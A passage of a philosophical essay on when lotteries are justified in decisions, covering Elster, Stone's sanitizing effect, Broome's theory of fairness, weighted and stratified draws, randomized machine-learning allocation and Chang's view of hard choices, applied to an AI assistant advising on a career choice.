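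He also finds the problem in an old theological dispute. Gataker wanted to show that lots do not reveal God's particular will. He observed that people sometimes draw lots using a past event that nobody present knows about, and that even God cannot change the past. Elster replies that God could have influenced the matching instead. A human cheat who knew the past event could do the same.

Elster's point does show that nobody can consistently condemn picking as irrational in itself and also recommend lotteries. A defender of lotteries must instead argue that it is sometimes better to pick at a stage where the pick doesn't influence the outcome.

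### The sanitizing effect

Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) defines a lottery as a process whose outcome is unpredictable given the available information. If nobody can predict the outcome, nobody can steer it towards an option for a reason. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect, and derives from it the general principle that lotteries make sense to the extent that it is important to keep reasons out of a decision. For example, if a shopper rolls a die to choose a tin of soup, a manufacturer can't influence the choice by paying for the middle shelf.

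A lottery keeps out good reasons along with the bad. In a 2012 review of the book for *Perspectives on Politics*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule distinguishes lotteries that break ties once the good reasons have been exhausted from lotteries used as a precaution when good and bad reasons are both present. Stone thinks the best justification for filling offices by lot in Athens was precautionary. Selection by merit would have let in some good reasons, but also corruption and partisanship, and keeping those out may have mattered more.

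To see what the precaution costs, suppose that one of two options is better. In a proportion *g* of cases, a good reason leads an adviser to the better option, and in a proportion *b*, a bad reason leads the adviser to the worse one. In the remaining cases the adviser is equally likely to land on either. The adviser then finds the better option with probability

*g* + ½(1 − *g* − *b*) = ½ + ½(*g* − *b*).

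A fair coin picks the right option with probability ½, so the coin does better exactly when *b* is larger than *g*. If *g* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, and replacing it with a coin would be a mistake even though it is sometimes corrupt. Real influences are rarely this easy to count, but anyone who proposes a lottery as a precaution has to claim something like *b* > *g*, not just that bad reasons exist.

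A lottery can sanitize a decision without giving everyone the same chance. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials drew from serial numbers 1 to 9,000. Elster reports that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would almost never happen if every number had an equal chance. Men with those numbers were more likely to avoid an early call-up. The lots had not been mixed properly, a failure that also spoiled the draft lottery of 1970. But if nobody knew about the bias in advance, it could not have been used to protect a friend. The 1940 draw could therefore have kept every reason out and still have been unfair because the odds were unequal.

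Stone's book acknowledges that the sanitizing effect also ends once the outcome is known, because people then know whom to bribe. A reviewer on the blog Equality by Lot raises this as an objection to a legislature drawn by lot, whose members would serve far longer than a jury and would have neither parties nor re-election to restrain them. Corruption can also happen before the draw. The committee that approved names for Florence's bags could keep an enemy out of office by leaving his name out, even if the draw itself was honest.

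### The just lottery rule

Stone's general principle says when a lottery makes sense. He goes further and claims that justice sometimes requires one. His "just lottery rule" says that an agent must use a fair lottery when all of the following hold:

1. The situation is indeterminate, so the relevant reasons do not settle who should receive the good.
2. The agent has to allocate the good, and may not simply keep it or throw it away.
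3. The good is scarce: there is not enough for everyone who has a claim to it.
4. It is homogeneous, so that no unit of it is better than another.
5. It is lumpy, which means that the agent cannot divide it into shares.
6. A group of parties have claims to it, and their claims are homogeneous, so nobody's claim is stronger than anybody else's.

A case with one kidney and three patients who need it equally badly would satisfy every condition. If one patient needed it much more urgently, the claims would no longer be alike, and the doctor should give that patient the kidney. If the good were money, the doctor could split it.

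The reason the doctor may not pick is less obvious. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, says that justice here demands efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Picking any one of the three patients gives an efficient and fair outcome, because the kidney isn't wasted and the patient who receives it has as strong a claim as anyone. But Stone says fair treatment shows only in the intentions of the person who allocates the good, not in who receives it. A doctor who picks a patient for having the nicest manners has treated the others unfairly, even though the same patient might have won a draw.

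This explains why a lottery is permissible more clearly than why it is compulsory. A doctor who picked without favouring anyone would have equally good intentions. A duty to draw lots seems to depend also on the fact that people often can't tell what motivated them, and that patients can't know the doctor's motives. A lottery gives everyone evidence that favouritism played no part. The duty is then strongest for officials who answer to the public, and much weaker for a grandmother with one chocolate left and two grandchildren who trust her.

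*Good reasons for losers* (2022) gives a rival account of what a lottery has to provide. It argues that losers deserve a reason to accept the result, and that equal chances beforehand are not a sufficient reason unless the result could also easily have gone the other way. Many lotteries that depend only on people's ignorance fail this test. Suppose the hospital ranks the three patients by a list of numbers that someone sealed in an envelope ten years ago. Nobody can predict or influence the ranking, so the list meets the requirements of Stone's sanitizing effect. Yet the patient at the bottom had no real prospect of winning once the envelope was sealed. Whether that gives the patient a complaint depends on what people owe one another when they distribute goods, and Broome's theory of fairness gives a different answer to that question.

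The choice between careers N and C fits the rule badly. The choice is indeterminate, and she can't have both careers in full, but they aren't interchangeable units of one good, and no group of people has claims to them. The rule comes closer to applying when she wants to hire a cabinetmaker, if the workshops have claims to the job at all.

### Whether everything reduces to one effect

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010), Stone examines the arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives in Elster's *Solomonic Judgements*. He concludes that all three depend on the sanitizing effect, and that every other argument for or against a lottery must ultimately depend on it too.

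The reduction works well for incentives, since bribing an official is pointless if the bribe can't affect the draw. It also works for fairness as Stone understands it, because a doctor who draws lots can't act on a dislike of one patient. It works less easily for indeterminacy. When good reasons have run out, a lottery has none to exclude, but a pick wouldn't use any either. Stone therefore has to add that bad reasons tend to influence the choice when there are no good ones to settle it. That is plausible for an official with friends among the applicants, but much less so for someone alone at home choosing between two identical tins of soup. If Stone is right, indeterminacy by itself ensures only that a lottery excludes no good reasons, which is no argument for preferring it to a pick.

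The claim about *every* argument goes too far. Stone's three arguments leave out honesty, which Elster called the basic reason for lotteries. A person who tosses a coin to admit that she has no answer values the admission, and she might do so even if no bad reason had tempted her. Elster also says he would prefer a shorter life expectancy with a wide spread to a longer one with a known date of death, because the certainty would be intolerable. Here he wants the uncertainty itself and has no interest in keeping reasons out.

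Political lotteries are another counterexample. Many people want to draw legislators at random because a large random sample resembles the population. Stone tries to explain this by the sanitizing effect, but the reviewer on Equality by Lot finds this unconvincing. An American jury case supports the reviewer. Atlantic City arranged its potential jurors by the fifth letter of their surnames, and Elster notes that some panels therefore had many Jewish or Italian names. No one wants a particular juror because of the fifth letter of their surname, so the method kept reasons out about as well as a coin would, but some panels were still unrepresentative.

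Vermeule's own counterexample concerns people who can't agree on what counts as a good reason. If one side wants to distribute flats by need and the other by length of residence, both may accept a lottery as their second choice. Stone could reply that each side values the lottery for excluding what it sees as the other's bad reasons. This reply seems fair, but it stretches the idea of a bad reason, because "bad" now means only that somebody objects. Similarly, a couple who disagree about whether security or independence should decide where they live might both settle for a coin toss, but a woman deciding alone has nobody to compromise with.

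### Bad reasons in an assistant's pick

Whether an assistant should draw lots between N and C therefore depends largely on what would otherwise influence its answer. The most obvious danger is commercial interest. If the company behind the assistant received a fee for every student it sent to a nursing college, the company would have a reason to favour N unrelated to the woman's life.

Training might also give a model habits that serve nobody's interest. A model could name nursing first because the text it learned from mentions nurses far more often than cabinetmakers, or because the people who rated its earlier answers liked sensible careers. The strength of such leanings would have to be measured. In Stone's terms they are causes rather than reasons, but a lottery would keep them from influencing the choice as effectively as it does a fee.

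The influence of her own wording is harder to judge. Suppose she writes two lines about nursing and a long, affectionate paragraph about her grandfather's workshop, and the assistant answers "cabinetmaking". It may only be echoing her emphasis, or it may have responded to good evidence of what she wants but hasn't yet admitted to herself. A coin would ignore the paragraph in either case, so an assistant that used a lottery too early would lose the ability to respond to what she writes, which is what makes it worth consulting.

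It is also unclear why a bad reason should matter if N and C are truly incomparable. The formula for *g* and *b* assumed that one option was better, so a bad reason could lead to the worse one. Here neither option is worse, so if a hidden fee sends her into nursing, her career is no worse than the one a coin would have given her.

Part of the harm is that somebody has used her trust for their own purposes, which she could reasonably resent even if she enjoys nursing. Another part appears only when many people ask. Suppose 100,000 people are torn between these careers and follow the same assistant's advice. If it picks nursing 80 per cent of the time, it sends 80,000 of them into nursing, where a fair coin would have sent about 50,000. The extra 30,000 might be no worse off, but one company would have redirected a large share of a generation's would-be cabinetmakers without anyone asking it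 to. If each person had asked an aunt instead, the aunts' biases would have differed and partly cancelled out.

A lottery is only one way to deal with this. The company could refuse the fee or disclose it, or the assistant could recommend neither career and let the woman pick for herself. If the assistant does draw lots, it needs a device outside the model, such as a separate program that generates a random number. A model that is told to answer at random and answers "nursing" may be doing what Stone calls picking, subject to all the same influences.

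Stone's point about timing also applies here. Suppose the program draws cabinetmaking and the assistant then writes its answer. It can put cabinetmaking at the top, as the draw requires, but give it one dutiful sentence and follow that with three enthusiastic paragraphs about nursing. The draw doesn't sanitize those paragraphs, because the assistant writes them after it. The assistant would do better to write both descriptions before the draw and leave them unchanged, although a leaning towards nursing could still affect how it writes them.

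## Broome: fairness and the claims of people

Broome values a lottery for what it does for the people who want the good, while Stone values it for keeping reasons out of the decision. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asked when, if ever, fairness requires a random choice because there is not enough of a good for every candidate. He argued that a utilitarian approach was inadequate, and returned to his own theory in "Fairness" (1990).

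Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who would benefit equally from it. Giving it to either does the same amount of good. A coin toss leads to one of those two results, so it does no more good, and a utilitarian has no reason to bother with it. Yet many people think tossing the coin would be better than simply giving the kidney to Ann. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, traces this objection to the economist Peter Diamond, who raised it in 1967 against John Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism. Broome's theory is meant to explain what the toss adds.

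### What people are owed

A claim, in Broome's sense, is a reason to give a person a good because it is owed to her. Suppose Ann owns a factory that would close without her. Her employees' jobs are a reason to give her the kidney, but the hospital doesn't owe it to her to protect those jobs. It may owe her treatment because she is ill, which would give her a claim. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources of claims, and otherwise relies on our ordinary understanding of what a claim is.

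A need doesn't give someone a claim against everybody. Piller imagines needing an onion for his dinner. He might have a claim against a neighbour he has helped, but hardly anyone else owes him an onion.

Broome thinks we should satisfy people's claims, and that we should also satisfy them in proportion to their strength. He calls only the second requirement fairness. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the difference with Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. If he pays them 10 and 30, each gets half of what he is owed, which is fair. If he pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the rest, each gets a quarter, and on Broome's theory that is just as fair. Romeo still ought to pay out all 40, but only because of the first requirement. Wintein and Heilmann think he also treats Abram unfairly by leaving him short, however he treats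 Benvolio, so they add an absolute dimension to Broome's comparative one.

Broome's version implies, oddly, that the hospital would treat Ann and Ben with perfect fairness if it threw the kidney away, because both would get nothing. Broome accepts this, and it fits at least one familiar use of the word "fair". The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom the police beat during the Columbia University protests of 1968, reportedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, because the police had beaten everyone.

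Of course, the hospital should not throw the kidney away. For Broome, fairness is one good among others, and saving a life outweighs it.

### A chance as second best

A doctor who gives the kidney straight to Ann ignores Ben's equally strong claim. A coin toss also leaves one of them without a kidney, but it treats them equally in one respect, because each has the same chance of getting it. Broome calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction". Wasting the kidney is fairest, the toss is less fair, and giving it straight to Ann is least fair. But the toss is best overall once we also count the good the kidney does.

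On Broome's theory, a lottery reduces unfairness without removing it, so even the loser of a perfectly conducted lottery has suffered some unfairness. When the hospital ranked patients by a list sealed ten years ago, the patient at the bottom had a complaint, but the losers of a fresh draw would have had one too.

It also means that a lottery can be wrong because the good is not valuable enough. Piller describes children who cannot agree on a Sunday outing. Their parent offers to draw lots, but they reply that they would rather stay at home than watch a sibling win. Broome would have to agree that staying at home is fairer. The parent must then judge whether the outing is worth the unfairness.

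The number of people helped can also outweigh fairness. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one, all with equally strong claims. A coin toss gives all six the same chance, so Broome counts it as fairer than saving the five outright. But the toss saves ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3 people on average, two fewer than saving the five outright. Broome can agree that a rescuer should save the five, because he never claimed that the fairest procedure is always the right one.

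### When one claim is stronger

Stone's just lottery rule applies only when nobody's claim is stronger than anybody else's. Broome also defends lotteries between unequal claims, where reasons have not run out. Suppose Ann's claim to the kidney is very slightly stronger than Ben's, so the doctor has a reason to prefer her. If Ben was entitled to a 50 per cent chance when the claims were equal, Broome finds it implausible that this tiny difference should leave Ben with no chance.

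He therefore proposes a weighted lottery. If *s*ᵢ is the strength of person *i*'s claim and there is one indivisible good, that person's chance is

*p*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

Claims of strength 51 and 49 give chances of 51 and 49 per cent.

Broome has a further argument for sometimes using lotteries when claims are unequal. If we used them only when claims were exactly equal, the smallest difference between claims would outweigh all the fairness a lottery can contribute, and fairness seems too important for that. Piller thinks the argument is good but admits that it won't persuade someone who denies that a lottery between unequal claims is fair.

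The philosopher Brad Hooker is such an opponent. In his example, you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. If a life is a thousand times as important as a finger, a weighted lottery would give me about a one in a thousand chance of getting the medicine, and you would die if I got it. Hooker thinks it would be completely fair to give it to you without a lottery. Piller replaces this with a case in which both people would gain the same thing. Two workers have finished a job early and one of them may go home. One has worked for nine hours and the other for only one. A lottery weighted 90:10 might send home the person who worked for one hour, and Piller agrees that this would be seriously unfair.

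His answer is that a doctor or an employer can be unfair both in the chances people get and in the result. We can put this into a rough formula. Let *s* be the stronger claimant's share of the total claim strength, so that the weaker claimant's share is 1 − *s*. Refusing to hold a lottery takes a chance of 1 − *s* away from the weaker claimant. Call the unfairness of this *a*(1 − *s*). Holding one brings a probability of 1 − *s* that the weaker claimant wins, and that result is more unfair the wider the gap between the claims. Call its unfairness *b*(2*s* − 1). The lottery is then fairer if

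*a*(1 − *s*) > *b*(1 − *s*)(2*s* − 1), or 2*s* − 1 < *a*/*b*.

So a lottery is fairer only if the gap is small enough. If *a* is half of *b*, a lottery is fairer at 51:49, where the gap is 0.02, but not at 90:10, where it is 0.8. Broome's theory doesn't determine the ratio of *a* to *b*, and Piller says that we have to judge it ourselves. He also points out that Broome's own summary recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

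Claims can also be as hard to compare as careers. Elster doubts that we can always say whether a teenager or a middle-aged man needs a treatment more. Piller considers one patient who will lose an arm and another who will lose a finger. He thinks that any chance between about 75 and 98 per cent would adequately reflect the stronger claim, and suggests that we could choose a number in that range at random and then hold the lottery with it. But if every number in the range is equally likely, the first patient's chance before either draw is 86.5 per cent, so this method still gives the stronger claim a precise weight, the midpoint of the range.

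### Ten kidneys

Broome put the idea of proportional chances to Elster in the discussion after the 1987 lectures, and Elster tested it with an example. Ten old and ten young patients need a kidney, and there are ten kidneys. With a transplant, an old patient can expect to live for five years and a young patient for twenty. If we measure need by expected years, each young patient's claim is four times as strong as each old patient's. When there are *k* units of a good, each person's chance is

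*p*ᵢ = *k* × *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ),

as long as nobody's chance comes out above 1. The strengths add up to 10 × 5 + 10 × 20 = 250. An old patient therefore has a chance of 10 × 5/250 = 1/5 and a young patient a chance of 10 × 20/250 = 4/5.

The hospital could pair each old patient with a young one and hold a separate lottery within each pair, with odds of four to one in favour of the young patient. Everyone would then have the right chance, and the hospital would use all ten kidneys. On average two would go to old patients, but the number would vary. Elster worries that all or most of the winners might be old. With this method, old patients have a 0.6 per cent chance of getting six or more kidneys and an 11 per cent chance of getting none. If they got none, the draw would still have been fair *ex ante*, before anyone knew the result, but *ex post*, once the result was known, the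 old patients would be no better off than if the hospital had ignored them.

Elster's remedy is to stratify the draw, which means dividing the candidates into groups and fixing how many winners come from each. The hospital draws two names from the ten old patients and eight from the ten young ones. Each old patient still has a 1/5 chance and each young patient a 4/5 chance, but a lopsided result is no longer possible.

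Elster's other objection still applies to a stratified draw. Two young patients will go without a kidney while two old patients, who are assumed to have less need of one, receive one. The draw yields 8 × 20 + 2 × 5 = 170 years of life, whereas ten young recipients would gain 200. Elster thinks that once a hospital has decided to allocate kidneys by need, it is perverse to withhold them from some very needy people and give them to others who need them much less. He expects the young patients who lose to find this "monstrously unjust", which would make the arrangement psychologically unstable. He offers the objection tentatively and says the question needs further clarification.

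Broome could reply that giving all ten kidneys to the young is also unfair, because ten people with real claims would get no chance of one. That is true, but it doesn't show which unfairness is worse. He would do better to use Piller's answer. Claims that differ by a factor of four are not roughly equal, so he can accept Elster's verdict on this case and still defend a lottery among patients whose expected gains are, say, nineteen and twenty years. The drawback is that his theory then departs less from ordinary practice than the remark Elster reports suggests.

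The old patients might also dispute the figures. If young people have a claim to a reasonably long life, their claims are stronger. But if sick people have a claim to medical treatment, age makes no difference, all twenty claims are equal, and each patient should have a chance of one half. The hospital therefore has to decide what the patients have a claim to before it can set their chances, and Piller counts this among the questions that Broome's theory leaves open.

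### Whether a chance is a share

In 1988 Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defended lotteries as a way of dividing things that we can't cut up. Ann and Ben can't each have half a kidney, so each gets a 50% chance of a whole one. But unlike dividing a cake, dividing the chances leaves a kidney still to be given out, and one of them gets all of it. If Ben loses, his earlier chance does nothing for his health. Stone and Tim Henning have both argued against Broome in this way, denying that a chance of a good satisfies any part of a claim to it.

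Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, also criticises the idea. According to Lazenby, Wasserman believes that a lottery can have expressive value, because it can show that we regard the candidates as equals, but that it has no value as fairness. Lazenby replies with cases in which one lottery follows another. Suppose Ann entered a draw last week and lost. This week one place is left in a new draw, and it can go either to Ann or to Ben, who has never been in one. Other things being equal, it seems that Ben should have it. This is hard to explain unless Ann's losing chance gave her a little of what she was owed, which leaves Ben further behind. The argument is persuasive for theatre tickets but less so for kidneys, since Ann needs a kidney as badly as she did a week ago.

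Lazenby still disagrees with Broome about how much a chance is worth. He argues that fairness in chances is lexically posterior to fairness in outcome, which means that it matters only when outcomes are equally fair. If Ann's claim is 51 and Ben's is 49, giving the kidney to Ann is the fairer outcome, and no amount of fairness in the chances can make up for the difference. This avoids Elster's objection about the two young patients. But it also restricts lotteries to exact ties, so even the smallest difference in claims would deprive Ben of any chance, which Broome found implausible.

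Piller thinks the whole objection rests on a misreading of Broome. On his interpretation, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not Ben's claim to the kidney. Broome then needs only the premise that giving people chances is one relevant way of treating them, alongside giving them the good itself. Whether a chance is worth having doesn't matter. This reading fits some of what Broome wrote, though Piller admits that Broome used "surrogate satisfaction" ambiguously. But the premise may need further support. The hospital could also treat Ann and Ben equally by sending them equally polite letters, and that would do nothing to make up for giving Ann the kidney without a lottery. Presumably equal chances matter more than equal letters because Ann and Ben want the kidney and a chance might get it for them. So Broome still seems to need some connection between a chance and the good.

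Bradley (2014) suggests in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that going from no chance to a 50 per cent chance is worth more than going from 50 per cent to certainty. If, for illustration, the value of a chance *p* is the square root of *p*, then giving the kidney straight to Ann has a value of 1 + 0 = 1, while giving each patient a 50 per cent chance has a value of about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. This would explain why a lottery is better without treating a 50 per cent chance of a kidney as half a kidney. It would not console the loser, because the value lies in the chance, which is gone once the coin has landed.

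Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, instead proposes that claimants in these cases have two types of claim. If Ben has one claim to the kidney and another to a fair procedure, a lottery he loses can satisfy the second completely while leaving the first entirely unsatisfied. This describes the loser's position well, since he still has no kidney but has no complaint about how the hospital decided.

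### Options with nobody behind them

All these arguments apply only when somebody could be treated unfairly. The choice between nursing (N) and cabinetmaking (C) involves no such person, because nobody can owe anything to a career. So Broome's theory gives an AI assistant no reason to draw lots between N and C for the careers' sake, however evenly matched they are. The assistant does owe the woman something, such as honest and careful advice, but tossing a coin doesn't provide it.

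Options that are people, or belong to people, are different because people can have claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, follow Broome in holding that even the best candidate has no claim to work for a company without vacancies, but may acquire one, based on merit, once there is an opening. Elster thinks instead that social gains should guide hiring, and that applicants have a right to equal concern and respect but not to a fine-tuned evaluation. Both views allow an employer to draw lots among good applicants, but only the claims view gives a rejected applicant grounds for complaint if the employer doesn't.

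### Lotteries for ranked people

Jain and colleagues discuss employers, hospitals and welfare offices that rank people by a machine-learning score and usually give the *k* available places to the *k* people with the highest scores. Everyone else has no chance, however narrowly they missed. An even lottery has the opposite fault, because it gives strong and weak claims the same chance. Jain and colleagues propose drawing one name at a time, with each person's chance equal to their share of the total claim strength of those still in the draw. For the kidneys, this gives each old patient a chance of about 27 per cent instead of Elster's 20, because most of the names drawn are those of young patients, and the old make up a growing share of those who remain.

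They also describe a partial lottery to deal with Hooker's objection. Suppose 200 people apply for 50 interviews. The top 25 get one automatically. The next 50 enter a weighted draw for the other 25 places, and the remaining 125 are not interviewed. The lottery then affects only people whose scores are close to the cut-off, which is where Broome's argument is most convincing.

Their second argument for drawing lots applies when many organisations choose from the same people. The systemic exclusion rate is their term for the share of people whom every organisation rejects. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all five use the same ranking, they interview the same quarter, and 75 per cent of the applicants never get an interview. If each employer held its own lottery with equal chances, that figure would fall to 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The concern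 is realistic, since Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies buy hiring tools from the same vendor, HireVue.

They simulated the effects of a lottery when each organisation accepted a quarter of the candidates. When most claims were near the average, the partial lottery reduced the expected proportion of successful selections by 2 per cent. It also reduced the exclusion rate by more than 20 per cent when more than two organisations were choosing. With only one organisation, the exclusion rate would not fall, because a draw would change who missed out but not how many.

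Real scores are also uncertain. Jain and colleagues imagined an office that wants to give places on a support programme to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Using records of unemployed people in Switzerland from 2003, they selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk, but only about 63 per cent of those selected were in that group. They then trained eleven versions of each model on different samples of the data. People got a place if all eleven versions put them in the top quarter. If only some versions did, they entered a draw, and their chances rose with the number of versions that had chosen them. For one type of model, the draw allocated 32 per cent of the places and reduced the success rate by just 0.2 percentage points.

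This is good evidence that an office can lose little by holding a lottery near the cut-off, because the models can barely distinguish the people there. But it supports a different argument from Broome's. Piller stresses that Broome did not mean lotteries as a response to ignorance. An expert who understood fairness and knew the strength of every claim would also hold one. The Swiss result gives even an office that doesn't care about claims a reason to draw lots, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so. If better data allowed accurate predictions, the office would lose more by drawing lots, and only the argument from claims would be left to justify the lottery.

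Jain and colleagues do not recommend lotteries everywhere. A criminal court, for example, must judge each defendant separately, and defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals.

### What an assistant owes the workshops

A cabinetmaking workshop that an assistant might recommend falls somewhere between a career and a job applicant. The owner wants the work and may deserve it, but a customer who needs a kitchen built owes local workshops very little. She can hire her cousin without treating anyone unfairly. As in Piller's onion example, the owner's need for work doesn't give him a claim against everyone who could hire him.

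The company that runs the assistant may owe him more. If most customers in a town ask the same assistant, the company has considerable control over who gets work there. If it has also told businesses that it recommends them on merit, they can reasonably expect it to do so. An author whose books the assistant might suggest to readers could have a similar claim. These claims are less clear than a patient's claim to treatment, and Broome leaves open where claims come from.

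Suppose the workshops do have claims. The assistant could treat them perfectly fairly, in Broome's sense, by refusing to name any of them, but this would help neither them nor the customer. It could also draw one name from the whole directory without looking at anyone's work. Piller discusses a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. The teacher treats all the students alike, yet they can rightly complain that nobody has read their essays. A good cabinetmaker could make the same complaint about a lottery that ignored quality. So the assistant would have to assess the workshops first and hold a draw only among those with roughly equal claims.

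Even then, the assistant can give another recommendation to the next customer, which it could not do with a kidney. If ten workshops have equal claims and 100 customers ask, the assistant could recommend each workshop ten times by taking turns. A separate draw for each customer would give every workshop ten recommendations on average, but one might easily get seven and another thirteen. Taking turns works like Elster's stratified draw, since it controls the result as well as the chances. Broome offers a lottery as second best for goods that we cannot divide, but the assistant can divide its recommendations among the workshops over many answers. However, a workshop owner who worked out the order could exploit it, for instance by having friends use up his rivals' turns.

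The customer's interests matter too. If one workshop is clearly better, the assistant should recommend it to her, even if a weaker competitor has some claim to a chance. She asked for help finding a good cabinetmaker, and she shouldn't have to accept a badly built kitchen for the sake of fairness to people she owes almost nothing.

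## The objection that important choices should not be left to a coin

Elster, Stone and Broome don't forbid the woman to toss a coin between nursing (N) and cabinetmaking (C), but they don't give her much reason to do it either. Ruth Chang thinks it would be a mistake. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), she imagines someone torn between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. This person has pictured both lives, asked people whose judgement they trust, gone over everything more than once, and concluded that their reasons have run out. They could now just take one of the careers, as they would take a can of soup, but Chang finds that odd. She thinks they should go on deliberating, as many sensible people do, in the hope of concluding that they have most reason to choose one of them.

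Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, read Chang as describing three ways to decide when reasons don't settle a choice: toss a coin, go through the reasons again, or will a new reason into existence. The coin is their interpretation of her chapter, where she objects to "picking" when reasons justify both options and to "plumping" when they justify neither. But her objection applies to coins too, because a coin can't give you most reason to choose the option it lands on.

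The case against tossing a coin seems to rest on three claims: that important choices should not depend on chance, that a person can create a reason for an option by committing herself to it, and that someone who tosses a coin gives up the opportunity to do so. Chang defends the second claim but rejects the first.

### Importance is not the explanation

It is puzzling that anyone would keep deliberating after her reasons have run out. She might be checking for mistakes, so Chang supposes that she is practically certain she has made none. This means she is certain enough that checking again would be irrational, as you can be about having turned off the lights. But if you were just as certain that your reasons had run out when choosing between chicken pot pie and roast squab for dinner, it would seem fine to take either dish. Only the career choice seems to call for more thought, even though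 reasons have run out in both cases.

Chang rejects the natural explanation, that careers matter more than dinners. She argues that importance can't restore reasons that have run out, and that if it did favour one of the careers, you would already have counted it. She compares citing it to pointing out that you are wearing red shoes. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* agrees that the stakes don't determine which decisions people should hand to a machine. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes big choices from hard ones. Marrying the person you love is a big choice but may be an easy one, while choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia can be hard although little depends on it.

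Swanepoel and Corks misdescribe Chang's view when they say she would accept a coin toss for an in-flight meal because the stakes are low, and reject one in hiring because the stakes are high. It is easy to read her examples that way, but she explains them differently.

The stakes may still matter in a way that her argument leaves open. Chang allows that it may take more to know that you turned off the gas oven than to know that you turned off the lights. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the woman has overlooked something that makes one option better, and let *D* be how much better it would be. A coin lands on the worse option half the time, so the expected loss from tossing is

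0.02 × ½ × *D* = 0.01 × *D*.

If *D* is 1 for the dinners and 10,000 for the careers, she loses 0.01 by tossing a coin for dinner and 100 by tossing one for a career. Another week of thought could therefore easily be worthwhile for the career, though it would be absurd for the dinner.

This is only a reason to delay the coin toss. It also weakens Chang's example, because it is hard to imagine being as sure about two careers as about two dinners. Some of our feeling that the person should keep thinking may come from doubt, which the example was meant to exclude.

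### How a commitment could create a reason

Chang's own explanation divides deliberation into two stages. In the first, you weigh what she calls given reasons, which include facts about the options and about what you want. If those don't settle the choice, you can *take* some consideration as a reason in the second stage. This creates a voluntarist reason, which gets its force from your will. The would-be acrobat might take the thrill of performing as her reason. She might even take something that had no bearing on the choice before, such as her cousin's whim that she join the circus, or the profits of trapeze-rope manufacturers in Korea. Together with the given reasons, the new one may give her most reason to join the circus, though Chang doesn't claim that it always will.

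If she had already weighed the thrill at the first stage, she seems to be counting it twice. Chang answers with an analogy from physics. An apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object, and one consideration can support an option twice if its force comes from two sources. The analogy shows how two sources could work together, but it doesn't show that the will is one of them. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that familiar norms, interests and values can't adequately explain it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is easier to understand than a commitment, because the promise may only trigger a principle about keeping promises that is already in force, while a commitment is supposed to create a reason without any such principle.

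Chang thinks the second stage matters for careers because of a person's "rational identity", the reasons that determine what that person has most reason to do across a range of choices. This identity can differ from how she sees herself. Someone may think of herself as shy when she has most reason to go bungee jumping and sing karaoke. If the woman takes craft as her reason for choosing C, craft may also count for more when she later decides where to live or how to spend her weekends. Choosing dinner rarely has such effects, although Chang says it might for a world-class chef.

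On Chang's account, a coin is inappropriate only if the choice lets a person shape their rational identity. Some people work mainly to pay for sailing, which is what they care about. For them, choosing between two jobs might be more like choosing between two dinners, and Chang's explanation would give them no reason to avoid the coin, however much money was involved.

### Following the will, or a liking

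Raz also thinks the will has a role when reasons don't settle a choice. In an example that Chang borrows from him, you choose between a banana, which is good for your heart, and a pear, which is good for your immune system, and neither is better overall. Raz thinks you can simply will to have the banana, and then you take it.

Chang sees two ways to understand willing an option, such as taking a banana. If willing it leaves your reasons unchanged, it explains what caused you to take the banana, but not how you could have most reason to take it. If willing it makes the benefit to your heart decisive, you have counted that benefit twice. Willing an option cannot just add weight to it either. Suppose your reasons have run out and you must either betray a friend or let a stranger suffer. Willing the stranger's suffering might make that option worse. Chang therefore has people willing a reason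 rather than an option.

But Raz can say that the person had enough reason to take either fruit and made up her mind, so he doesn't need to explain how she ends up with *most* reason to take the banana. The same seems true of many people who agonise over careers. They may report that they finally discovered the right answer, but they could have decided first and become convinced afterwards, as Elster would expect.

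Kay, in *When Reasons Run Out*, looks for something between a reason and a coin toss. Ann likes vanilla ice cream and detests chocolate, and she knows that neither flavour is objectively better. It is clearly sensible for her to take the vanilla, but it is hard to explain why if reasons come only from what the options are like and not from our attitudes to them. The fact that she would enjoy the vanilla more might explain this, but Kay points out that likings also seem to matter where pleasure is not at issue, as when you must choose which of two equally painful headaches to relieve.

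Perhaps, then, Ann's likings are just a convenient way to end her indecision, "internal coinflips" no different in principle from a coin in her pocket. Kay finds this unsatisfying because a policy of always taking the flavour Ann *dislikes* would end her indecision just as well. That policy would be harder to stick to, but it would still seem irrational if a demon removed the difficulty.

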